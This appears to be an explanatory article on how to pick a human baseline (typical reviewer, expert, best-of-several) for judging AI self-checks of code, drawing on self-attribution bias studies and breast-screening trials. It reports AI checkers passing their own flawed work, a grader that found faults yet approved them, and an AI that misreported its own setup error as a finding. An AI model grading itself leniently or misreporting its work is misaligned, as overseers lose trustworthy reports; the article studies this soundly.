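# Choosing the human baseline for judging whether an AI's checking of its own work is good enough

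## What self-checking is, and why "as good as a person" needs defining

An AI self-check is a review of an AI system's work by the same model that produced it. For example, a language model writes a code change, a proof or a report, then looks for errors in it, in the same conversation or a new one, and either passes the work or flags it. The author is whoever produced the work, and the checker is whoever reviews it. Either can be a person or an AI.

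The practice is common in software, where AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) now write more code than people can comfortably read. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, though 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models write about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Claude agents review every change, and a classifier decides, based on the risk, whether zero, one or two people must approve it.

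People usually justify replacing a human reviewer with an AI's self-check by saying that it does the job as well as the reviewer did. Testing this requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of specified people under specified conditions. Companies often make the comparison more loosely. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the announcement of a commercial review tool, describes reviews that catch bugs human reviewers often miss. That may well be true, but a claim in that form doesn't specify who the reviewers were, how long they had, or how much the bugs mattered.

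### Forms of self-check

The simplest form of self-checking is asking a model to review what it has just written, with the whole conversation still in its input, including the request and its own earlier reasoning. That context can help by showing what the work was for, but it can also bias the model's judgment. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and rate each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. For comparison, the models also rated patches in a new conversation, where the patch appeared as material from a user. The study measured AUROC, here the probability that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). It was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated the patch in its next turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Ratings were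 inflated most for bad patches. Telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself. The bias came from the patch appearing in the conversation as the model's own earlier output.

Those were models from 2025 or earlier, and an older result is similar. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the chance of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of that gap, so the models were able to fix many of these errors but did not do so without the prompt. The related bias that Khullar and colleagues measured also appeared in reasoning models, and a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce it.

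An obvious remedy is to have the same model review the work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested a strict version in which the fresh session sees only the finished work and an instruction to review it, using 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script with 150 planted errors. The fresh session found 27% of the errors and a single same-session review found 28%, though the fresh session raised fewer wrong findings. Song had first reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, but withdrew that claim after averaging over several runs and excluding one run with unverifiable records. A second review in the same session still did worse than a fresh one, which is a reason not to ask the same session twice.

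These two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Khullar and colleagues found the bias strongest when a model judged work it had just produced, and much weaker for work from elsewhere. Song planted errors rather than using the model's own mistakes, so a bias towards its own output may have had less effect.

A new session also does not change the model's training or habits of reasoning. *QED* (2026) describes a proof-writing system that at first ran its prover and verifier as separate calls to one model. The verifier often missed subtle flaws in that model's proofs.

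In either kind of review, the checker can use tools to run the program or a set of tests, and judge from the results as well as from reading. *Grading the Graders* (2026), drawing on earlier work, concludes that coding agents with feedback from running code consistently outperform those without it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that a reviewing model at OpenAI caught more critical issues, with fewer false alarms, when it had access to the whole code repository and could execute code. A checker with tools can still be too lenient. An engineer at Anthropic built one that clicked through AI-written web applications as a user would. Early versions identified real faults and then approved the work anyway, and the engineer had to rewrite the instructions several times to get reasonable grades.

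Tests also cover only what their writer thought of, and in a self-check the model writes them. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small software services from written specifications and write tests for each. They then ran those tests on versions of the services containing 46 seeded defects, which are errors planted to measure detection. The original instance's tests caught 85.1% of the defects, while tests by a fresh copy of the same model caught 95.4%. In one service, the original instance had correctly tied each payment's anti-duplication key to the user but never tested that rule, so a version that tied the key to the login session passed its tests in every run. Besides a clean session, the fresh copy had the advantage of seeing altered versions of the program that had passed its first tests, and it could write new tests for them.

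A review by another model is a cross-model check, and evidence about cross-model checks does not carry over to self-checks, or the reverse. A different model is not necessarily the better checker, though *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's blog post (paddo, 2026), illustrates why it might seem to be. In 29 of 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, models from other companies found at least one serious bug. Some of the code was new since Claude's review, and one large change accounted for 12 of the 29, so paddo calls the figures a signal and not a benchmark.

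Controlled experiments give mixed results on whether a different model checks work better than a fresh copy of the same one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports that a fresh copy paired with a different model found 56.7% of planted errors, against 42.7% for two fresh copies. But the pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. In Sion and April's experiment, the other company's model caught 85.1% of the seeded defects, ten percentage points less than the fresh copy.

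### Misses, false alarms and escaped errors

Measuring a checker requires an answer key that records which items are wrong, and people and AI must be scored against the same key. A checker's miss rate is the share of wrong items it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound items it flags. An escaped error is one that the author made and every checker passed. If the self-check is the only check, every miss is an escaped error, but if a person reads the work afterwards, an error escapes only when that person passes it too. In the survey that Kerner reports, only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks escaped defects.

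In an invented example, an AI writes 10,000 code changes, of which 500 are defective, and its self-check misses 200 of the defective ones. A typical reviewer, meaning someone drawn from the people who do the review today, would miss 250. An expert reviewer, chosen for demonstrated skill at reviewing, would miss 100.

| Checker | Defects caught | Defects missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI self-check | 300 | 200 | 40% |
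| Typical reviewer | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Expert reviewer | 400 | 100 | 20% |

A miss rate is easy to improve if nothing else counts. A checker that flagged all 10,000 changes would have a miss rate of zero and beat the expert. But it would also flag all 9,500 sound changes, a false-alarm rate of 100%, and someone would still have to review all 10,000 to find the 500 defects, just as they would without a checker.

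Measuring overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because a checker that passed every change would be right on 95% of them and catch no errors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case in hard scientific problems, where valid AI-written solutions are rare and a verifier can score well on accuracy by rejecting all of them.

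In the example, sound changes outnumber defective ones by 19 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many needless flags, 95 for each percentage point. The self-check correctly flags 300 defective changes, so at a false-alarm rate of just over 3%, about half the changes it flags would be sound.

Trębacz and colleagues express the trade-off for each proposed finding as the probability that it is correct times the cost it would save, minus the cost of having a person verify it, minus the probability that it is wrong times the damage a false alarm does. Only 5% of flags are correct for the checker that flags everything, so the savings from one real defect must cover 20 inspections and the damage from 19 false alarms. OpenAI's team chose to let its reviewer miss somewhat more in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a noisy tool. Pressure to flag more was already present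 in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), where contractors rated AI-written critiques of code partly on whether they caught a particular bug and left out nothing severe. Long critiques that covered many points typically got higher marks on both.

### What the phrase leaves open

In the example, the self-check is as good as a person if the person is the typical reviewer, since it lets 50 fewer defects through. But it lets through twice as many as the expert. Comparing it with the typical reviewer shows what would change if the AI took over now, while the expert shows what careful review can achieve. The gap between the two reviewers can be wide when reviewers are overloaded. Kerner reports that 58% of respondents said they understand the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes tests. Matching such hurried reviewers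 would be a real but modest achievement.

The phrase also leaves open which errors count. The table gives a misspelt log message the same weight as a security hole that lets one user read another's files, and paddo lists such a hole among the bugs Claude's review had missed. Two checkers can find the same total number of errors but differ in which ones they find. In Song's comparison of fresh and same-session review, the overall detection rates were a percentage point apart, but the fresh copy found 40% of the critical errors and 18% of the minor ones, while same-session review found 32% and 22%. Song did not test those differences for significance and they may be noise, but a team that looked only at the totals would miss them even if they were real.

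A checker's usefulness also depends on whether it tends to make the same mistakes as the author. Suppose a model misreads a specification and writes code to match the misreading. A copy of that model may misread it in the same way and find the code correct, while a person with the same average miss rate might spot the problem at once. The extent to which two parties err on the same items is called error correlation, and a miss rate measured on someone else's mistakes does not capture it.

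In the example, the AI missed 200 of its own 500 defects. If a team had planted 500 errors instead, the AI might have missed a different number, probably fewer. Khullar and colleagues point out that tests using fixed examples can make a self-check look more reliable than it is on work the model has just produced. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer recovered a larger share of known issues in human-written code than in code written by the model underlying the reviewer. They suggest that AI-written code may differ in how hard it is to check, so shared blind spots are only one possible explanation.

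### The limits of the analogy with medicine and annotation

Medicine and annotation research have long compared one reader's judgement with another's, and much of that experience is useful here. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and trials have replaced one of them with an AI. In annotation studies, people label texts or images, for instance as hateful or harmless, and researchers test whether a model's labels could replace theirs. Both fields have had to decide whether the fair comparison is with an average reader, a specialist or a panel, and what to treat as the truth when good readers disagree.

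However, these studies mostly test an AI that checks or replaces human judgement, not one that checks its own work. When a radiologist reads a mammogram first and an AI reads it second, the cancers that both miss show how far a person and a machine share blind spots. A model may share many more blind spots with a copy of itself. So the studies can guide the choice of human baseline, but their error rates are not estimates of how well a self-check works. A closer parallel would be one AI giving both readings of the same mammogram.

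## Identifying the human process the AI check would replace

An AI check usually replaces a review process rather than one person working alone. Several people may look at the same piece of work, someone settles their disagreements, and some work gets little or no review. A team needs to describe this current process, called the incumbent process, before deciding whose performance to measure.

### Describing the incumbent process

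Breast-cancer screening is a good worked example because programmes have written rules and researchers have counted what happens at each stage. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing each other's verdict, which is called double reading. If both consider it normal, the woman gets a negative result. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists, not necessarily the original readers, discuss the images and decide whether to recall her for further tests.

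The details vary between countries. In Germany, the discussion includes both first readers and at least one head radiologist (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In the UK, when readers disagree, a third expert or a panel decides, a step called arbitration (ISRCTN trial registry, 2025, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme*). Screening in the US relies on a single reader (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026, *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*).

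An AI that reads mammograms "as well as a radiologist" would therefore match most of the first-line process in the US but only part of it in Europe. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of past Danish mammograms, the first reader alone had a sensitivity (the share of cancers found) of 63.7%. Double reading with arbitration reached 73.9%, with almost the same specificity (the share of women without cancer whom the process clears). An AI with a sensitivity of 68% would find a larger share of cancers than the first reader but a smaller share than double reading with arbitration.

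The stage of the comparison matters as much. In Stockholm, the two first readers flagged 4,104 of 55,581 women, and the discussions reduced this to 1,629 recalls, of which 250 led to a cancer diagnosis. An AI's unfiltered flags are comparable with the 4,104. Comparing them with the 1,629 would hold the AI to the standard of a second, slower stage of review that its flags had not been through.

Practice also differs from the written rules, though in screening the gap can be small. In Stockholm, the second reading was missing for only 124 of the women, or 0.2%. Code review is looser, and at Anthropic the number of human approvals depends on a change's risk, so there is no single human process to compare with. Elsewhere, some reviews are nominal. Some engineers in Kerner's survey check little more than whether the code runs.

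Review times can help identify nominal review, but they are hard to interpret. Eisemann and colleagues found that radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that an AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left untagged. The tagged images may have been easier to read, or the tag may have made the radiologists less careful. The researchers did not time radiologists working without the AI, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

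In the invented example, a typical reviewer who reads all 10,000 changes misses 250 of the 500 defects. Suppose that in practice reviewers approve one change in five without reading it, and that defects are spread evenly. Then 100 defects go through unread, the reviewers miss half of the other 400, and 300 escape in total. The self-check misses 200, and it is useful to compare that with both the 300 and the 250. Switching today would catch 100 more defects than current practice does, but the team could get half of that gain by enforcing its existing rule that reviewers read every change.

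For AI-written work, the description should also cover the person who used to do the writing. A developer who writes code by hand reads it while doing so, and may fix errors before any reviewer sees them. When a model both writes and checks the code, the developer's reading is lost as well as the reviewer's. A team that compares the self-check only with the old reviewer overlooks any errors the developer would have caught.

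It also matters who settles disagreements. In a self-check, the model that wrote the code may itself decide whether to act on an objection to it. German radiologists also help settle disputes about their own readings, but in a meeting with a colleague and a head radiologist.

### Adding, replacing and removing

A team can add an AI check to its existing reviewers, replace one of two reviewers with it, or use it with no human reviewer. Each decision needs a different comparison. The table shows these comparisons for the invented example, assuming that checkers miss defects independently of one another and that a single flag is enough to stop a defect. The first assumption may not hold for real checkers.

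| Decision | Review now | Escaped errors now | Proposed review | Escaped errors then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a check | One typical reviewer | 250 | Reviewer and self-check | 100 |
| Replace one of two reviewers | Two typical reviewers | 125 | One reviewer and self-check | 100 |
| Remove people | Two typical reviewers | 125 | Self-check alone | 200 |

The self-check misses 40% of errors in all three cases. Adding it to the two reviewers cuts escaped errors by more than half, and replacing one reviewer with it cuts them slightly. Replacing both reviewers with it raises escaped errors by 60%, even though it misses fewer errors than either reviewer alone.

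Dembrower and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of all 55,581 women, and a case went to discussion if any of the three flagged it. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found.

| First reading | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
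| Two radiologists (incumbent process) | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |

All three alternatives met the study's standard, which was to find at most 15% fewer cancers than two radiologists. Adding the AI to the two radiologists found 19 more cancers but required 46% more discussions. Replacing one radiologist with the AI found 11 more cancers. It also flagged 21% more women, but 4% fewer were recalled because the discussions filtered out so many of the extra flags. Without the discussions, the same AI would have looked much worse on false alarms.

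The last row supports removing people only from the first reading. Radiologists still discussed every case the AI flagged and decided whom to recall. They also knew what the first readers had concluded. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that this knowledge made the radiologists more likely to dismiss cases that only the AI had flagged, so the study may underestimate the AI's ability to find cancer. For the same reason, it may underestimate how many women would be recalled if the AI did the first reading alone, since the radiologists would then have no human verdicts to consult.

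The study also cannot show how many cancers all three readers missed, because only recalled women had further tests. It also cannot link cancers found later to one way of reading, because all three readers assessed every woman's mammogram.

Rerunning old cases is cheaper than a study like this, but it handles disagreements badly. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, an Australian study that reran old cases, found that replacing one radiologist with AI cut the number of readings by 41.4% and slightly lowered cancer detection, whereas ScreenTrustCAD had found a small increase. *AI for mammography screening*, a commentary on ScreenTrustCAD, points out that past records do not contain the decisions arbitrators would have made about the AI's flags, so such simulations probably underestimate what the AI would add. Old code-review logs have the same gap, because they do not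 record how reviewers would have responded to an AI's comments.

### MASAI: one reader in place of two

MASAI, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022 it assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

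The AI gave each mammogram in its group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score while reading. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists were instructed to display these marks only after reading the images themselves. They could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting, as in the control group. When the AI failed to produce a score, which happened for 0.7% of mammograms, the case received standard double reading.

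About 7% of the mammograms scored 10, so more than nine in ten women had a single human reader. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some grow quickly after a clear mammogram, but readers overlooked others, so the rate is an indirect measure of escaped errors.

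| Measure | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44.2%. Consensus meetings rose only slightly, from 1,958 to 2,023, so the saved work did not simply move to a later stage.

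Gommers and colleagues conclude that AI-supported screening was non-inferior to double reading on interval cancers, using a margin set in advance that allowed a rate up to 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI support, but this reflects only about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 with double reading, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial could therefore rule out a 20% increase, but it did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the interval also included no difference.

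The difference in sensitivity, by contrast, was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the improvement comes from the extra detections. Some of these may be cancers that would otherwise have been found in a later round, and others may be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Finding the slow-growing ones raises sensitivity without helping anyone. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which is somewhat reassuring.

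MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist with this AI can do the work of two radiologists without it, for most women in a programme like Sweden's. It does not show that the AI can read mammograms alone, because radiologists read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores, and made every decision to recall. They also often overruled the AI. Their instructions were to recall women with roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

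The AI also changed how the radiologists read the images. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make them more alert to high-risk images and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. The increase in cancer detection grew from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the full trial, perhaps because the radiologists learned to work with the system. These results therefore measure the radiologists and the AI together, and we can't separate out what the AI could do alone. Jessie Gommers, quoted in the medical journal AJMC, said the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

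Routine use in Denmark has had similar results. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in the national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI-assisted reading, and the reading workload fell by a third.

### Adding a check and keeping both readers

Unlike MASAI, the German study PRAIM kept two radiologists reading every mammogram and added AI to their work. It covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The AI tagged mammograms it classified as clearly normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and changed their verdict after 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer.

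Eisemann and colleagues estimate that screening with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and that slightly fewer women were recalled. The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, and a case counted as AI-supported if either of its two readers used it. Some read the images tagged as normal quickly in the viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 with AI support and 6.0 without. The estimates of 6.7 and 5.7 come from a statistical correction for who read each image and how the AI had tagged it. The correction held up in several checks, but the result depends on it in a way that MASAI's does not.

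An added check is useful only if people act on it properly. In the 2000s, US clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection, software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms for radiologists to reconsider. Early studies suggested that it would help radiologists find more cancers, but later comparisons in routine practice found little or no improvement in accuracy. Most of the marks were false alarms, and radiologists grew used to dismissing them. Measuring the software's detection rate alone would not have revealed this problem, because it arose from how radiologists and the software worked together. A team that plans to add an AI check to human code review should likewise measure the bugs that get past the combined process.

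These differences in design make an average across the studies hard to interpret. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pooled results from MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which AI supported a single reader. The combined result was 13% higher detection, with a confidence interval from 17% lower to 55% higher. The review reports that figure for completeness but advises against using it, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

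### Removing the human reader

AITIC, a Spanish trial that reported in 2026, came closer to removing people. It included 31,301 women, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, and compared standard double reading with a partly automated process. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening* says that in the automated process, mammograms the AI rated low-risk counted as normal without any human reading. Two radiologists with AI support read the others.

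According to the abstract reproduced by cancer.fr, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, so the automated process did not meet the trial's criterion for non-inferiority on that measure. Detection and recalls rose only with ordinary digital mammography. Both stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast.

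Eisemann and colleagues had simulated a similar arrangement with PRAIM's data, in which nobody read the 56.7% of mammograms that the AI tagged as normal. In the simulation, detection was 16.7% higher than with standard double reading and recalls were 15% lower. The rise in recalls in the Spanish trial is a reason to be cautious about simulated savings, although it does not refute the simulation because the trial used a different procedure.

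PRAIM also gives some idea of what human readers contribute in the cases that look safest. In the AI-supported group, the AI tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal, and radiologists still found cancer in 20 of those women, about one in 7,700. This figure leaves out any cancers that the radiologists also missed. It is up to the screening programme to decide whether the saved work would justify missing the cancers that radiologists now catch.

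The Cancer Letter reported in *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) that the UK's new trial, EDITH, had begun recruiting and would invite nearly 700,000 women. ISRCTN's entry lists three groups: standard double reading, AI in place of the second reader, and AI triage that sends low-risk images to one expert and high-risk images to two. At least one person will read every image in every group, so even this trial, the largest in the field, will not test AI reading alone. The main results will come before the interval cancers are known, which will take more than three years of follow-up or a second round of screening.

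Some software teams have already gone further than the screening programmes. When a classifier exempts a change to Claude Code from human approval, only the self-check and any other automated checks remain. The relevant human baseline is what reviewers used to catch in changes of that kind, including any that the classifier wrongly classifies as safe. A miss rate averaged over all changes could hide a serious problem in the exempted ones, or suggest one that does not exist. To measure the baseline, the team would have to keep people reviewing a random sample of the exempted changes.

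## Choosing between typical reviewers, experts and panels

Once a team has described its incumbent process, it has to choose whose performance to measure. The baseline could be a typical reviewer, an expert, the best result among several people, or a panel that reaches a joint verdict. In the running example, the self-check misses 200 of the AI's 500 defective changes, and whether that counts as a pass depends on which baseline the team chooses.

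| Human baseline | Defects missed | Does the self-check (200 missed) do as well? |
|---|---|---|
| One typical reviewer | 250 | Yes |
| One expert reviewer | 100 | No |
| Three typical reviewers, one flag is enough | 63 | No |
| Three typical reviewers, majority vote | 250 | Yes |
| Three expert reviewers, majority vote | 52 | No |

The panel figures again assume that reviewers miss defects independently of one another.

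### How much reviewers differ

The choice matters because reviewers vary in ability. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws, some of which they had planted. The developers varied widely in how many flaws they found, and none found all seven. Experience was a poor predictor of how well they did. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so part of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to flag things.

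Dark Reading (2013) reported that the services firm Denim Group gave about 600 application developers a 15-question quiz on secure coding. The average score was 59%, and here too, developers with more than seven years' experience did no better. Most of the developers had less than three days of security training, and years of writing code may not include much practice at finding security flaws.

A team has to choose its experts by testing people on code with known defects, not by job title or length of service, and it has to count both their misses and their false alarms. Choosing typical reviewers is easier, since the team can sample from its recent reviews. If two of its ten reviewers do half the reviewing, their results should make up half the baseline.

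An average can also hide large differences between reviewers. An average miss rate of 50% might mean that every reviewer misses half the defects, or that half the reviewers miss 20% and the rest miss 80%. In the second case, a self-check that misses 40% is better than half the team and much worse than the other half. The team would catch more defects by using it to replace only the weaker reviewers than by using it to replace everyone.

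### The typical reviewer

The argument for using typical reviewers is that they are the people the AI would replace. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, points out that tests compare AI with real people, while arguments about replacing people often assume an ideal professional. His example is a study that took 195 medical questions that physicians had answered on a Reddit forum and put them to ChatGPT. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the physicians'. One physician advised seeing a general practitioner, who would "sort you out bro". Collins found that the physicians' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211.

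Physicians who answer strangers on Reddit are typical of physicians on that forum, but probably not of physicians in a clinic. The study is therefore good evidence about whether an AI could replace the forum's answers, but much weaker evidence about whether it could replace a consultation.

Breast screening has a better measure of the typical reader. People who read mammograms for the UK programme regularly take a quality-assurance test called PERFORMS, which consists of difficult cases with known outcomes. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial AI with 1,258 readers on ten of these tests, 600 cases in all. The study scored the AI at the threshold its maker recommends and at a lower one that matched the readers' specificity.

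| Measure | Average reader | AI, maker's threshold | AI, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.5% | 88.7% | 92.1% |
| Specificity | 79.2% | 87.4% | Matched to readers |

At the maker's threshold, the AI found about as many cancers as the average reader and raised clearly fewer false alarms. At the lower threshold it found more cancers, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Lunit, which makes the AI, funded the study but had no part in producing it. An earlier PERFORMS study of 552 readers and 120 examinations found no difference between AI and human readers. Radiology Business reported that, with matched thresholds, the AI had 91% sensitivity and 77% specificity, compared with 90% and 76% for the average reader.

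So the AI passes if the baseline is one average reader. But UK screening uses two readers and arbitration, which in the Danish study described earlier found about ten percentage points more of the cancers than the first reader alone. The AI's lead over the average PERFORMS reader was only 1.2 points at one threshold and 4.6 at the other, so it might well do worse than the full process. It might also do worse than the best individual readers, but Taib and colleagues did not compare it with them separately.

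An AI can match the typical reviewer and still do the job badly, because typical reviewers may do it badly too. Matching them shows only that switching to the AI's self-check would not let more defects through. In the example, the self-check would still miss 200 defects, which may be too many for payment software. Rejecting it would not solve that problem, since the typical reviewer would miss 250. The team would need to improve its review in either case.

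The objection is stronger when human review has recently got worse. For example, the same reviewers might have missed only 150 defects before AI began writing most of the code, but miss 250 now because they have far more to read. The self-check would then pass against their current performance but fail against their performance a year ago. Some of the reviewers in Kerner's survey may be overloaded in this way. A team in this position should measure its reviewers at a reasonable workload as well as at the current one. Otherwise, the standard for the self-check will drop as the AI writes more code.

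### The expert

An expert baseline shows how much better review could be. The expert in the example misses only 100 defects, so a skilled person can find at least 100 of the 200 that the self-check misses. A team that measured only typical reviewers might conclude that the defects those reviewers miss are too hard to spot.

Raising the standard can reverse the verdict on the same work. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that scored AI models' work from 1 to 9. In late 2025, models scored 7, defined as "minimally sufficient", in roughly 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50%.

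Epoch AI, a research group, judged AI work by the standard it expects of its own staff. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65% of the rubric's requirements on average. They count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget (a limit on how much text they could produce), so 22% of runs returned no answer, and it presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. Someone who checked only whether the report was complete and clearly written could easily have passed it.

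Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Whether those two are good enough for that task depends on whether Epoch would otherwise give it to an employee or a contractor.

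Epoch's standard is a rubric of what its staff should do, not what they usually do, so it isn't strictly a human baseline. Staff may sometimes fall short of it too. But the standard isn't impossibly high. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Critics of expert baselines object that they hold an AI to a higher standard than people are held to. The objection is fair if a team will switch to the AI's self-check only when it matches an expert. Suppose the self-check misses 200 defects, the team's typical reviewers miss 250, and an expert would miss 100. The expert does not review the team's code, so if the team rejects the self-check, it keeps its typical reviewers and lets through 50 more defects.

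The expert is the right comparison for work that an expert would otherwise do. Suppose the team's experts have time to read 1,000 of the 10,000 changes, and the self-check handles the rest. If the team picks the 1,000 at random, they contain about 50 defects. The experts miss 10 of these and the self-check misses 180 of the other 450, for a total of 190, hardly better than the 200 the self-check would miss alone. If the team can pick 1,000 risky changes that contain half the defects, the total falls to 150. Replacing the experts on those risky changes with an AI that only matched the typical reviewer would let more defects through.

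There is also some reason to ask more of an AI than of any one person. A single model would check all 10,000 changes, so a weakness in it would affect all of them, whereas a careless reviewer affects only the changes they read. This supports caution about particular kinds of error, but not a general rule that AI must match the best people.

For a decision about replacement, the typical reviewer should normally be the main baseline, with the expert's result reported beside it. The team should choose the main baseline before it sees any results. Otherwise, supporters of the self-check can cite the typical reviewer's 250 and opponents can cite the expert's 100.

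### The best of several people

A team can also give the same work to several people and compare the AI with the best result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for AI research. Its eight open-ended tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The person or model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments. This separates judgement about experiments from programming skill.

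Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the relevant field, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing time to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

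This comparison was demanding in one way, because the model's score averages several runs on each task while the human score comes from the best attempt. Opus 5.5 would probably have looked even better against the average expert. But the best of two or three people may not be exceptional, and a larger group might have produced a higher top score. The tasks could also be scored quickly and reliably, unlike much real research.

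The strongest experts still did some things better than the models. Jaffe and Sherburn found that these experts first measured how much results varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a result would hold. Such differences are a good reason to study the best human attempts even when a model has the higher overall score.

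The best reviewer's result also depends on luck and on how many people take part. Suppose ten typical reviewers, all with a true miss rate of 50%, take a test with 40 defects. The one who does best will miss about 15 on average, or 38%. The self-check, with its miss rate of 40%, will miss about 16, so it will seem worse than that reviewer even though it is better than all ten. On a second test, the same reviewer would miss about 20. To find real experts, a team should choose them on one set of defects and measure them on another.

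### Panels

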